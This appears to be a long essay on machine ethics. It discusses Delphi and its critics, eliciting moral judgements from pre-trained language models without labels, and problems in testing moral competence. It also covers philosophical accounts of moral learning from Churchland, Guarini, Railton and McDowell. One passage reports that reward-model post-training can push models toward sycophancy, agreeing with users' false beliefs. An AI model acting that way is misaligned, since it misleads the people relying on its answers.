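Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Jiang and colleagues took the gap as evidence that developers have to teach models morality explicitly. But part of the gap may exist because Delphi had also learned how the Norm Bank phrases its questions and answers. The test examples came from the same five collections and the same templates as the training examples.

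Delphi's handling of small changes to a situation is more impressive than its overall score. It labelled ignoring a phone call from your parents as rude, but ignoring one from parents who had abandoned you as okay. It labelled mowing the lawn late at night as rude, unless you lived in the middle of nowhere. The two-feature program could not make such distinctions. The researchers chose which examples to display, so these show that Delphi could make such distinctions, but not how often it did.

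### Delphi's failures and its critics

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many of its answers were offensive. Talat and colleagues decline to repeat these answers because others have documented them and repeating them would spread them further. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has biases and inconsistencies. To look for bias, they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to write 8,094 statements about the rights of 213 groups, such as immigrants, deaf people and Canadians, and checked whether Delphi affirmed a right for one group but denied it to another. They also replaced the version on the website with an improved one, Delphi+.

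Other failures are harder to see in a single answer. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined the moral principles behind Delphi's verdicts. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, the verdicts fitted liberal Western views, which put a person's autonomy above community and religious purity. This might be expected, since Delphi learned from the judgements of people who were mostly Americans on the internet.

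Some of what Delphi learned was not about morality. It answered "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are Mormon. Talat and colleagues point out that the first is a health warning and the second a religious rule. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about the rules, the speaker's goals, or what the speaker feels like doing, and only the first could count as ethical. The Norm Bank puts bad manners, bad health choices and cruelty under the same few labels, so training on it does not teach the network the distinction between morality and convention that nursery-school children already draw.

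Talat and colleagues also object that a line of text leaves out the situation. They cite a study in which people chose differently in a moral dilemma depending on whether they read it or acted it out in virtual reality. Judgements of written descriptions may therefore be a biased guide even to what the same people would think in the situation itself.

A deeper disagreement is over whether Delphi's answers describe moral opinions or make moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right, rather than normative ethics, which tries to establish what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that gives a moral verdict on any act anyone types in is normative, whatever its makers intended. The wording of the answers supports them, because "It's rude" is a judgement on the person who asked, while "Most of the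 people we asked would call this rude" would be a description of opinion that someone could check.

If the answers are normative, it matters how the network combines the judgements of people who disagree. Talat and colleagues recall a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a true weight to estimate. They think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way, since the majority can be wrong, as with the hostility to Roma people that majorities hold in parts of Europe. Moral views change because people argue with the majority, but with a finished network there is nobody to argue with or to blame. An individual worker could in principle answer for a judgement, but no worker made the new verdicts that Delphi produced from millions of old ones.

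This objection is strongest where people disagree or where most of them are prejudiced. It is weaker in the many cases, such as driving home drunk, where the majority is right and a machine could follow it without doing harm. Talat and colleagues could accept that and still say that you can't tell from a record of agreement which cases the majority gets right.

### Working from both ends

In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues said they worked bottom-up, from people's judgements, because applying moral theories to complex real situations is "arbitrary and simplistic". Talat and colleagues thought this dismissed the expertise of other fields, and noted that the paper represented almost exclusively computer scientists' views.

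In 2022 Jiang and colleagues revised *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, changing its title to a question and adding the philosopher Regina Rini as an author. The revised paper also discusses the objection that generating moral judgements reinforces norms, and whether contradictory opinions can produce consistent decisions.

Jiang and colleagues ground their bottom-up method in the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed a procedure for ethics that starts from people's moral judgements and looks for principles that fit them. Twenty years later he added top-down constraints, so that principles of justice can overrule a popular belief. He called the process of adjusting judgements and principles to each other reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues present their model, Delphi, as a first step in building the bottom-up part, with top-down constraints to follow.

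This is a reasonable reply to the objection about majorities, because it agrees that common opinion needs correcting. But the Delphi that the public used had no top-down part, so nothing in it could correct common opinion. Rawls's 1951 procedure is also an awkward precedent for crowdsourcing, because it began with the considered judgements of people he called competent judges, not with everybody's opinions. These judges had to be reasonable, informed about the world and sympathetic to the interests of others, and nobody checked whether the anonymous forum voters were.

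Jiang and colleagues also had a practical reason. Software already screens job applications and drives cars, and they doubt that regulation and human supervision can keep up with it. Talat and colleagues reply that a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and that machines can follow safety rules and help people decide without making moral judgements themselves. That is a good answer for cars, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that will discuss any subject, since users will ask it questions such as whether to tell their sister about her husband's affair, and declining to answer also has consequences.

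### Judgements that come with the language

GPT-3's low score was the main evidence that general language models need a moral textbook, but that evidence is weaker now that models pick up a great deal of moral judgement in pre-training. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that language models have a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations, because a person can read only so many books while a model "basically knows the Internet". This breadth of reading explains why a model might have learned many moral opinions, but not why it would choose well among them.

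Post-training then affects which opinions the language model expresses. Developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it then scores new answers in people's place. Training on these scores moves the language model's moral answers closer to human values, but it can also move them towards whatever pleases the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* attributes sycophancy to training that encourages answers to match users' beliefs, including false ones.

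In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that earlier systems did so badly on moral questions that even minimal competence seemed a hopeless aim. That changed with instruction-tuning, a form of post-training in which models learn to follow requests. Instruction-tuning could have taught the models morality, or it could have got them to answer moral questions using what they had already learned.

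### Drawing out judgements without labels

Alizadeh and colleagues tested this second possibility by trying to get moral judgements from four language models that had only been pre-trained, without showing them any human labels. The models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which other researchers published in 2025. It takes a pile of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best in the model's own estimation. The score for a set of labels is

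$$\text{score} = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - \text{contradictions}$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is the label under consideration, and $\alpha$ sets how much the first part counts. The first part is high when the model, having read all the other claims with their labels, finds each label easy to predict. The second part subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labels on which A is better than B and B is better than A.

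Suppose there are three claims: that quitting without notice is polite, that leaving a party without saying goodbye is rude, and that visiting a friend in hospital is kind. Take the labels false, true, true. If the model, shown any two of these, gives the remaining one a probability of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, the logarithms add up to about −0.55. Now label all three true. The model might give "true" for the first claim only 0.2, and the odd label might make it less sure of the second, at 0.6, with the third still at 0.9. The total is about −2.23, so the first set of labels wins. (The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic is the method's.)

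Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with a few random labels, proposes changes, and keeps those that raise the score. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

When the researchers simply asked for answers on 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, the smaller Llama did barely better than guessing and the larger one got about 75% right. The Llama versions with commercial post-training scored about 8 percentage points higher. With the coherence method, all four pre-trained models reached at least 81%. Three of the four did slightly better after training on their own labels than after training on human ones.

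Results on the ETHICS collection varied by type of question. The smaller Llama went from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality and from about 58% to 80% on questions about duties and fairness, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people. Their own example of a utilitarian question makes this doubtful, because it involves very little weighing of consequences. It asks whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant if it made a little brother giggle or if it wore him out enough to take a nap. People might also reasonably disagree about the answer.

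Alizadeh and colleagues also reused the human-rights statements from the Delphi project. The pre-trained models gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases, the post-trained chatbots in 9.85%, and the models with the coherence method in 4.1%. All of them made fewer errors on statements about what rights people *should* have than on statements about what rights they *do* have. The researchers suggest the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. A simpler explanation is that some answers counted as errors may be factually accurate. The groups include people from North Korea, and the rights include leaving any country. A model that rejects the claim that North Koreans have that right may be biased, or its answer may accurately describe what happens at the border.

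These results strongly suggest that much of the moral content was in the models before anyone gave them moral labels. They do not show that the models worked it out independently of people, because the pre-training text is also full of human judgements. The correct answers that Alizadeh and colleagues used to score the models came from people too. The method removes the need to pay people to label examples, but it also removes some control over whose judgements the model learns. Delphi was trained on judgements from workers and forum users whom researchers could at least partly describe, whereas a pre-trained model learns from everyone whose writing is in its training text, in proportion to how much they wrote.

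Some of the score may also come from memorization. The Norm Bank and ETHICS existed years before these models, and the pre-training text could have included parts of them with their answers. Even without memorization, labels that are consistent with one another may be wrong. In a society where nearly every writer approved of slavery, labels marking it as acceptable would predict one another very well, and the method would select them. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for concepts that stand out clearly in what the model has learned, and that people still need to check the results.

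The old worry about averages also applies to the newer method. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on detailed, real dilemmas. The models matched human judgements when people largely agreed, but failed to reproduce the range of opinion when people were divided, which is when they are more likely to need advice. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did when explaining their judgements. Prompting them to consider more values closed much of the gap, so they were capable of some of the missing variety but did not show it by default.

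### When a right answer may be an imitation

Alizadeh and colleagues say that their results show moral *reasoning* in pre-trained models, but their tests asked only for "true" or "false". In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues criticise testing whether models predict the right verdict and not how they reach it. They add that the usual test scenarios come with the morally important features already picked out, and that few tests check whether a model can tell when it needs more information before judging. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements.

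In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for measuring moral competence in language models. They borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it. Freire and colleagues note that inferring competence from performance is safer with people. A person who speaks good French usually does so because they know French, but a language model's good moral answer might come from an ability to weigh moral considerations or from a similar answer somewhere in its training text.

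Philosophers and psychologists wrote most of the standard dilemmas long ago, and the internet is full of discussion of them. A model that approves of pulling the lever in Switch and disapproves of pushing in Footbridge may therefore only be repeating the most common answers. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that researchers therefore need questions that are new to the models.

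The roadmap's example is a man who donates sperm so that his son and the son's partner can have a child. The son would then be the legal father of his own half-brother. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that the case looks like incest but raises different moral issues. Nobody has sex with a relative, and the child has no more genetic risk than the donor's other children by an unrelated woman. A model that matched patterns would probably condemn the arrangement for the wrong reasons, while one that followed the relevant considerations would not raise objections that don't apply. A question like this becomes less useful as a test once it is published, and this one has appeared in *Nature* and in the press, so it can end up in the training data of future models.

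Changing the format of a question can also reveal that a model is imitating moral judgement. The roadmap cites a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or answer briefly in their own words. People can be inconsistent in this way too, but someone whose view on euthanasia depended on the format of the question would not seem to have a firm view. Haas and colleagues want testers to run the same scenario in many wordings and formats before drawing any conclusion.

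Another difficulty has been called moral multidimensionality: many considerations bear on a moral question at once, and they affect one another. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test has to vary both kinds of detail and check that the answer changes only when it should. Models often change their answers when testers add details that don't matter. Each extra detail also multiplies the number of versions to test. With ten details that can each be present or absent, one scenario has 1,024 versions, and somebody has to decide the right answer for each.

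The last difficulty is pluralism, which accounts of the roadmap describe in two ways. May explains that people's norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so a single set of correct answers is not enough to test a system used everywhere. He and his co-authors suggest that the world may need an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues point out that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable one of their own. Together, these problems make testing particularly hard. If a model condemns eating beef in one conversation and recommends a steakhouse in the next, it may be adapting sensibly to two users, or its answers may only reflect how each question was worded.

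*Position* (2026) also points out that most evaluations test whether models share people's moral priorities, such as caring about honesty, but few test whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. Two people who both value honesty can disagree about whether a house seller has to mention noisy neighbours, and a model may score perfectly on a test of whether it values honesty without being able to settle that question.

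Haas and colleagues care about competence for a practical reason. A hospital that wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant cannot test it on every patient in advance, so evidence that the model responds to the right considerations would be the best sign that it will keep getting the answers right. A facsimile that never failed would also satisfy the hospital, but no finite set of tests can show that a facsimile will never fail. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Many ordinary people already prefer AI's moral reasoning to that of human advisers, including the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*, and May warns that plausible-sounding advice does not prove moral expertise.

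## Is a child's moral learning a kind of network training?

A child's brain stores much of what she learns in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and experience changes those strengths little by little. Training an artificial network also changes connection strengths in many small steps. In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland concluded that learning morality consists of tuning a network, and worked out what this would imply about the nature of moral knowledge.

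### Moral categories as regions in a space

One of Churchland's examples is a network that learned to recognise faces in photographs. Each unit in its middle layer responds to a picture with some level of activation. With three units, the activations are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. With 80 units, the space has 80 dimensions, but the geometry works the same way. Before training, the points for different pictures are in no useful order. Training changes the connections until faces are in one part of the space and everything else is in another, male and female faces are apart, and photographs of the same person cluster together. Churchland calls the centre of such a cluster a prototype.

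He proposed that people have a space like this for conduct. It separates acts that matter morally from acts that don't, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, then lying from cheating, stealing and murder, with similar vices close together. When a person sees a theft, her senses produce a pattern of activation that lands near her prototype of stealing, and she sees the act as stealing without checking it against a definition.

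An example with two units and invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose a woman's prototype of lying sits at (0.9, 0.2) and her prototype of tact at (0.2, 0.8). She hears a man tell his sister that her dreadful haircut looks lovely, and the remark lands at (0.6, 0.5). That is 0.42 from lying and 0.50 from tact, so she feels pulled both ways, which is how Churchland explains moral ambiguity. Then she learns that the sister is about to walk down the aisle. The same remark now lands at (0.4, 0.7), which is 0.71 from lying and 0.22 from tact, so it seems more like tact to her.

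Churchland thought that people who argue about morality are mostly trying to change how the other person sees the case. In a dispute over abortion, one side calls the embryo a clutch of cells and the other calls it a miniature person. Each side draws attention to some features of the case, hoping that it will look more like one prototype and less like another, rather than deducing a conclusion from premises the other accepts.

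The account fits Haidt's description of intuition as fast, parallel pattern-matching. Greene and Railton both hold that narrow experience produces bad intuitions, and the account offers a mechanism for this, since a skewed sample of cases leaves the regions in the wrong places. But the moral space was a conjecture, unlike the face network, which had been run as a program. Learning to recognise birdsong or to cheat at cards would also tune connections, so even someone who accepts the whole account still needs to know what makes the tuning go right. Churchland himself called the artificial learning methods of his day a poor reflection of what happens in real brains, and he wrote that a theory of the brain would not be a theory of justice.

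### Guarini's network

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy is a particularist, meaning he thinks people can judge rightly without moral principles. When critics asked how anyone could then learn the difference between right and wrong, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. To test this suggestion, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small network on moral cases.

Guarini's network takes in a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", and then a motive or a consequence. Each phrase is encoded as eight numbers. The middle layer has 24 units, and another 24 units store a copy of its previous state, which gives the network a short memory. A single output unit should give 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. The cases involve two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network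 on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

Guarini took some of the cases from a well-known argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagines that you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself, and Thomson argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape a burden imposed by others as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set had four examples of each kind and the test set had 33 of each. The network classified all 66 test cases in line with its training.

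The network also gave sensible answers to incomplete cases. Guarini had never directly trained it on "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, but it classified that case as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a string of numbers that was new to the network, making the case "Jill (something) Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results". The network classified this as permissible. Killing seemed to count against an act and escape from a burden in its favour, even when each appeared without the other.

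Guarini then looked at where the cases fell in the 24-dimensional space. The network had arranged them by similarity as a by-product of learning to classify them, without being trained on which cases were alike. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end of the direction in which the cases varied most, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

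Oddly, the network classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but in the middle layer at least one such case was closer to the permissible cases. Guarini measured closeness with Mahalanobis distance. In one dimension, this is the distance from a group's centre divided by the group's spread, so a point can count as closer to a widely spread group even if that group's centre is farther away. He accepts that another measure might give a different result. Guarini attributes the mismatch to the connections into the middle layer giving more weight to escaping the burden, and the connections out of it giving more weight to the killing. He compares this to a person who condemns abortion after rape and approves of disconnecting the violinist, but feels that the two are alike. Such a person might reason from one case to the other and change her mind, which the network had no way to do.

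Guarini concluded that the network had learned contributory standards. Read as one of these, "killing is wrong" means that killing always counts against an act, though how much it counts can vary and other considerations can outweigh it. Such a standard needs no list of exceptions because it does not settle the verdict by itself. Nobody wrote any standards into the network, so Dancy was right that it could learn without being given principles. But Guarini thinks the best description of what it learned does include principles of a kind. He had already raised this doubt about Dancy in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010).

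Guarini's result is good evidence that training on verdicts can produce something like principles, at least in a small domain. It is weaker evidence about human morality, where philosophers dispute whether cases follow any such principles. Guarini had already divided each case into morally relevant phrases, and a network that receives features separately is likely to end up weighing them separately. But a child who sees one boy shove another has to work out whether it was an attack, an accident or a game. Guarini acknowledges that what holds for his network may not hold for more complex systems.

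### The analogy with language

Children have the same difficulty with language. They hear a continuous stream of sound that isn't already divided into words, and they get little explicit teaching, yet within a few years they can understand and produce sentences they have never heard. For a long time many theorists thought that only an inborn grammar could explain this. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that general learning methods might be enough for both language and ethics.

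Railton's argument about language has two parts. The first parallels his objection to inborn moral rules, since an infant with an inborn grammar would still have to distinguish speech from other noise and find its repeated units. The second is that computer programs had begun to learn the hidden structure of language without a programmed grammar, by using general methods to build compact models that predicted large amounts of text. He gives the example of a system translating the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?", which could learn to prefer "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" to "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgia. He asks whether similar methods could extract the morally relevant structure of situations from exposure to human interaction, and whether children do roughly this.

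Railton's question looks better now than it did in 2020, because Alizadeh and colleagues found a good deal of moral judgement in models trained only to predict text. But morality is harder to learn this way than language. A child can learn a language by speaking as the people around her do, because nearly every sentence she overhears is acceptable in that language. Their conduct is a much less reliable guide to morality. A child who learns to behave exactly as her community does may have learned to be kind to her cousins and cruel to the family across the river. She also needs some way to distinguish what people do from what they ought to do, which prediction alone won't provide.

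### Where the two processes differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 55 million by her tenth birthday. Meta said it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 200,000 times as many as the child has heard. A talkative family might double her total, but the model would still have been trained on about 100,000 times as many words.

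Most of that text has nothing to do with right and wrong, so moral examples need a separate comparison. If a child hears somebody praise or blame an act 20 times a day between her second and tenth birthdays, she hears about 58,000 moral judgments. Delphi's 1.7 million, including rewordings, is about 29 times as many. The 20 is a guess, but it would have to be far too high for the true ratio to be anywhere near 200,000. The simulated child of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues learned from only 500 observations, but it had a head start that no real child has.

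It isn't obvious whether a child or a model will do better in new cases. A learner that needs many examples will do badly on kinds of situation that people seldom write about. But a model trained on 11 trillion words has been exposed to far more kinds of situation than any ten-year-old, so fewer cases are new to it.

Children and artificial networks also differ in where their corrections come from. In the artificial networks Churchland described, a separate "teacher" program measures how far each answer is from the correct one. A girl who pushes her brother may be scolded, but she also sees him cry, and he may refuse to play with her. Railton adds that infants constantly form expectations about what will happen next and adjust them when they turn out to be wrong. This resembles pre-training, which also gives the learner constant feedback without anyone labelling anything.

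The difference matters when the teacher is wrong. If a father tells his daughter that mocking a classmate is harmless fun, she can look at the classmate's face. A network trained on the label "harmless fun" can only compare it with other text. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, similarly worries that post-training on human ratings produces a machine that people can teach to think anything about morality. He compares a device that weighs objects with one that can come to hold any view about what they weigh. Children are unreliable too, since they absorb prejudices, but they have some evidence that does not come from their teachers. This should help most when the teachers share a mistake.

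Children are also selective about whom they learn from. Railton reports that infants watch how reliably and competently people deal with others, and that this affects whom they later imitate, whether or not they are close to those people. In basic pre-training, a passage changes the model's weights regardless of who wrote it. Developers can leave out bad sources or favour good ones, but then the developers are selecting, not the model.

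Children's lessons usually come in some kind of order, whereas developers usually shuffle pre-training text at random. Churchland thought that a learner often has to master simple skills before it can learn harder ones. Guarini's results give this some support. With one training method, his network was corrected only after it had taken in a whole case, and with the other it also had to classify the case as it built up, phrase by phrase. The second method was always faster, and some networks that could not learn at all by the first method learned by the second. Breaking a lesson into parts can therefore determine whether a network learns, but these results don't show that two networks that had both learned the same cases would judge new ones differently.

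Infants also influence what they learn next, by looking, reaching, asking and provoking. The two-feature program from the worked example cannot do this. Suppose every act in its training set that breaks a promise also causes harm, and every other act does neither. The two weights will then always be equal, however many examples it sees, and it can never determine which feature matters. A child in this position can ask whether breaking a promise would still be wrong if nobody got hurt. One broken promise that harmed nobody, labelled "not wrong", would make the weights differ. So the ability to choose the next example could improve judgement in new cases more than a great deal of extra data would. A developer could add the missing example, but only after noticing the gap.

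Adults also give children reasons. A boy who learns only "don't hit your sister" may still pinch her. If he learns that hitting is wrong because it hurts her, he can work out that pinching is wrong too. He may also apply the reason too widely and accuse the nurse who gives his sister an injection, and then he needs a further reason.

Guarini found it hard to fit reasons into his network. He imagines someone who knows that rape and slavery are both wrong but has no concept of autonomy. She may see nothing else that the two have in common. Once she learns the concept, she sees them as alike, and the change can be sudden. To get the same effect in the network, Guarini would have to add autonomy to the descriptions of all the relevant cases and retrain the network. He doubts that people change their minds that way. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013),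 he accepts that the network by itself cannot represent or offer reasons.

Language models do not have exactly this limitation, since a user can explain autonomy to one during a conversation and get different answers afterwards. Some developers also use reasons in post-training. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own draft answers using written principles and rewrites them, and developers train it on the results. To find out what the reasons add, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same verdicts, give only one of them the reasons, and test both on kinds of case that neither had seen in training. If the copy with reasons did no better, we could not assume that models learn from reasons as the boy who stops pinching does.

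Finally, children go on learning after they leave home. Churchland thought people could keep refining their moral skills for as long as they had the opportunity and the intelligence. The nurse who told the daughter about her father's cancer may get a complaint from the father, and she will probably handle the next call differently. Ordinary use does not change a network's weights, so a network that made the same mistake would go on making it until somebody retrained it. What it learns from one conversation is usually gone in the next unless the developers store it or use it in later training.

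Fixed weights also offer some protection, however. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that continued training can damage a model's behaviour even when nobody intends it to. A model that learned from everybody it talked to would also learn from people who wanted to corrupt it. Adults run this risk too, but a bad companion usually corrupts one person at a time, while a corrupted model could affect many users.

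### Raising a model

Aydin and colleagues want training to become more like upbringing. They object that developers usually build a model's abilities in pre-training and add its values afterwards, which they compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". Users can easily get round values added this late. Aydin and colleagues want values to be part of training from the first token, so that a model's knowledge and skills become hard to separate from its values.

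The proposed method would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I". *Moby Dick* would become a book that this "I" is reading today. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The model would learn to predict conversations in which the "I" is a student, a friend or a member of a family. The lessons would also get harder. For honesty, the model might start with simple definitions, go on to historical cases of corruption, and finish with hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Existing language models would do the rewriting, since nobody could rewrite trillions of words by hand.

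Railton gives a reason to think that values and abilities might grow together. If ethics were a separate component added to a finished intelligence, somebody could remove it and leave the intelligence intact. He doubts that human ethics works like this, and cites as suggestive evidence psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He grants that some manipulative people are intelligent and successful, but thinks they live off a cooperative community that they could not have built.

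Model raising deals directly with the order of lessons and the timing of values, but it does much less about the other differences. A story in which an "I" sees somebody cry is still text, and the model still learns by predicting the next word. Nothing the model did made the person cry. The model also doesn't choose its next lesson, and its teacher is another model, whose moral mistakes could pass into every rewritten page. The sample text shows how easily this could go wrong. The grandfather says that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the "I" agrees, where a real grandchild might have asked about people who are never kind back. The grandfather's reason for being kind is to get kindness in return, whereas Railton's standard for moral learning requires a concern that moves people for its own sake.

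In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) add explicit principles to the idea of raising a machine, which they trace to Alan Turing. In 1950, Turing suggested that it might be easier to build a childlike machine and educate it than to program an adult mind, and he expected that the teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the pupil. Drechsler and Plump want some of the pupil's values to be checkable, so they write them as a ranked list of properties that a program can test.

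In Drechsler and Plump's main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, and protecting life has rank 100. Lying would violate truthfulness, which has rank 50. The program counts each action's violations at every rank, compares the counts from the highest rank down, and stops at the first difference. Here that is rank 100, so it chooses the lie. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives, and the program still records that the lie violated truthfulness. If two actions have the same number of violations at every rank, it reports that it cannot decide. Drechsler and Plump would use such cases to write new lessons.

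This is a ranked list of principles like the one Charisi and colleagues described, but here it is used in training. It also depends on outside information about what each action would do. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a correct program can still choose the wrong action if that information is wrong. Children don't learn from a ranked list, so this part of the proposal is closer to top-down ethics than to upbringing.

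Neither proposal includes a trained model. Drechsler and Plump wrote a small program that compares actions, and Aydin and colleagues call their paper food for thought. We therefore don't know whether a raised model would judge new cases better than an ordinary one with the same abilities.

### Learning morality along with everything else

Under a ranked list, a small breach of a higher principle also always matters more than a large breach of a lower one. Drechsler and Plump's illustrative ranking places privacy (40) above commitments (30), so unjustifiably revealing one trivial private fact would be judged worse than breaking every promise the agent has made. They concede that a strict order may be too rigid.

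Sharadin thinks a similar assumption lies behind much of machine ethics. Most researchers who want machines to respond to human values start with moral values and treat the rest as an afterthought. He calls this strategy Morality First, and points out that humour, good music and accurate beliefs are valuable too. When he was writing, he knew of nobody who was trying to align a model's sense of humour. He argues that the strategy would make sense if morality were more important than other values, if the techniques that worked for morality could be reused for the others, and if morality normally outranked the others when they conflicted, but he doubts all three.

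On importance, he gives the case of an act that is slightly disrespectful to somebody but makes your own life enormously better, where it is far from obvious that the disrespect should decide what you do. He also denies that moral failures are always the most dangerous kind, since a machine that could not tell accurate beliefs from false ones would be very dangerous too. If a system were 99% accurate about both morality and evidence, and he could improve only one of them slightly, he would toss a coin to choose. This is convincing for accurate beliefs, but a system with a poor sense of humour will rarely cause serious harm, so developers may still have good reason to leave some values until later.

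Sharadin doubts that techniques can be reused, because different values depend on different features of the world, as temperature and air pressure do, and being able to sense one doesn't give you a way to sense the other. Pre-training is some evidence against this, since a single procedure teaches a model manners, grammar and moral opinions together. Sharadin grants that the leading systems had quickly become better at common-sense moral reasoning. But he argues that training on morality first could distort what a system learns about value, and that the usual benchmarks would be bad at detecting the distortion.

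A best man's speech at a wedding is full of remarks that would be insults elsewhere, and a listener with no sense of humour would think the speaker was being cruel. To judge the speech morally, a listener has to know what a joke is, and also that one joke about the groom's first wife went too far. If many moral judgements depend on other values, as this one depends on humour, a network trained only on moral examples would make mistakes in new cases, and a test built from the same kind of examples would not reveal them.

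Children learn jokes, manners, truthfulness and fairness from the same people in the same years. The nursery-school studies suggest that children also learn to tell which kind of value is involved, which a Delphi label such as "It's bad" doesn't specify.

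## What keeps moral judgements consistent in new cases?

A girl learns that it is unfair to grab a toy from a smaller child. A few weeks later she sees a man push to the front of a queue and calls that unfair too. Nobody has told her that the two cases are alike, yet most adults would agree with her, and with one another about many other cases they have never discussed. A network trained on examples of fairness has to judge new cases in the same way, so it helps to know how people do it.

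McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued against the obvious explanation of the girl's consistency, which is that she has picked up a rule, perhaps one she cannot state, and applies it to each new case. He argued that this explanation is wrong for morality and even for arithmetic, where it looks most plausible.

### McDowell's argument

McDowell's example of a virtue is kindness. A kind person cares about people's feelings but also recognises when someone else's rights matter more. A teacher who gives a weak essay the class prize to avoid upsetting the pupil who wrote it has treated the other pupils unfairly, and McDowell would not count that as kindness. Any moral consideration can turn up alongside any other, so every virtue requires recognising when another consideration matters more.

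McDowell thinks that nobody can write down a mature moral outlook as a set of rules, a claim known as uncodifiability. If a kind person tried to write down hers, however carefully, she would meet cases in which following the rules mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind about anything. McDowell does not prove this. He follows Aristotle in holding that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part, and he expects anyone without a prejudice in favour of rules to agree.

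Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith oppose views of this kind, but they describe the sort of experience that makes the claim tempting. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024, first published in 2000), somebody learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. A rule could cover all three judgements, but it is hard to be sure that no further fact would require an exception.

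People resist the idea that morality cannot be codified because it seems to leave morality without any consistency. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) explain the worry this way in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*. Acting rationally means acting consistently towards some end, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without following something like a rule. McDowell calls it a prejudice to assume that consistency requires rules, and answers it with an example from Wittgenstein.

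A pupil learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and nobody can get him to admit a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the instruction "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that". We can't settle the matter by saying that a normal pupil has the right rule in his mind, because our only evidence of what is in his mind is what he has said and done so far, which also covers a limited number of cases. Introspection doesn't help either, since the pupil who wrote 1004 could have said beforehand, with complete confidence, that he would never write it after 1000.

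McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people will write 1002, but he wants to change our idea of what that confidence rests on. Supposing that a rule works in the mind like clockwork adds no support, since we have no more evidence for the clockwork than for the prediction that people will write 1002.

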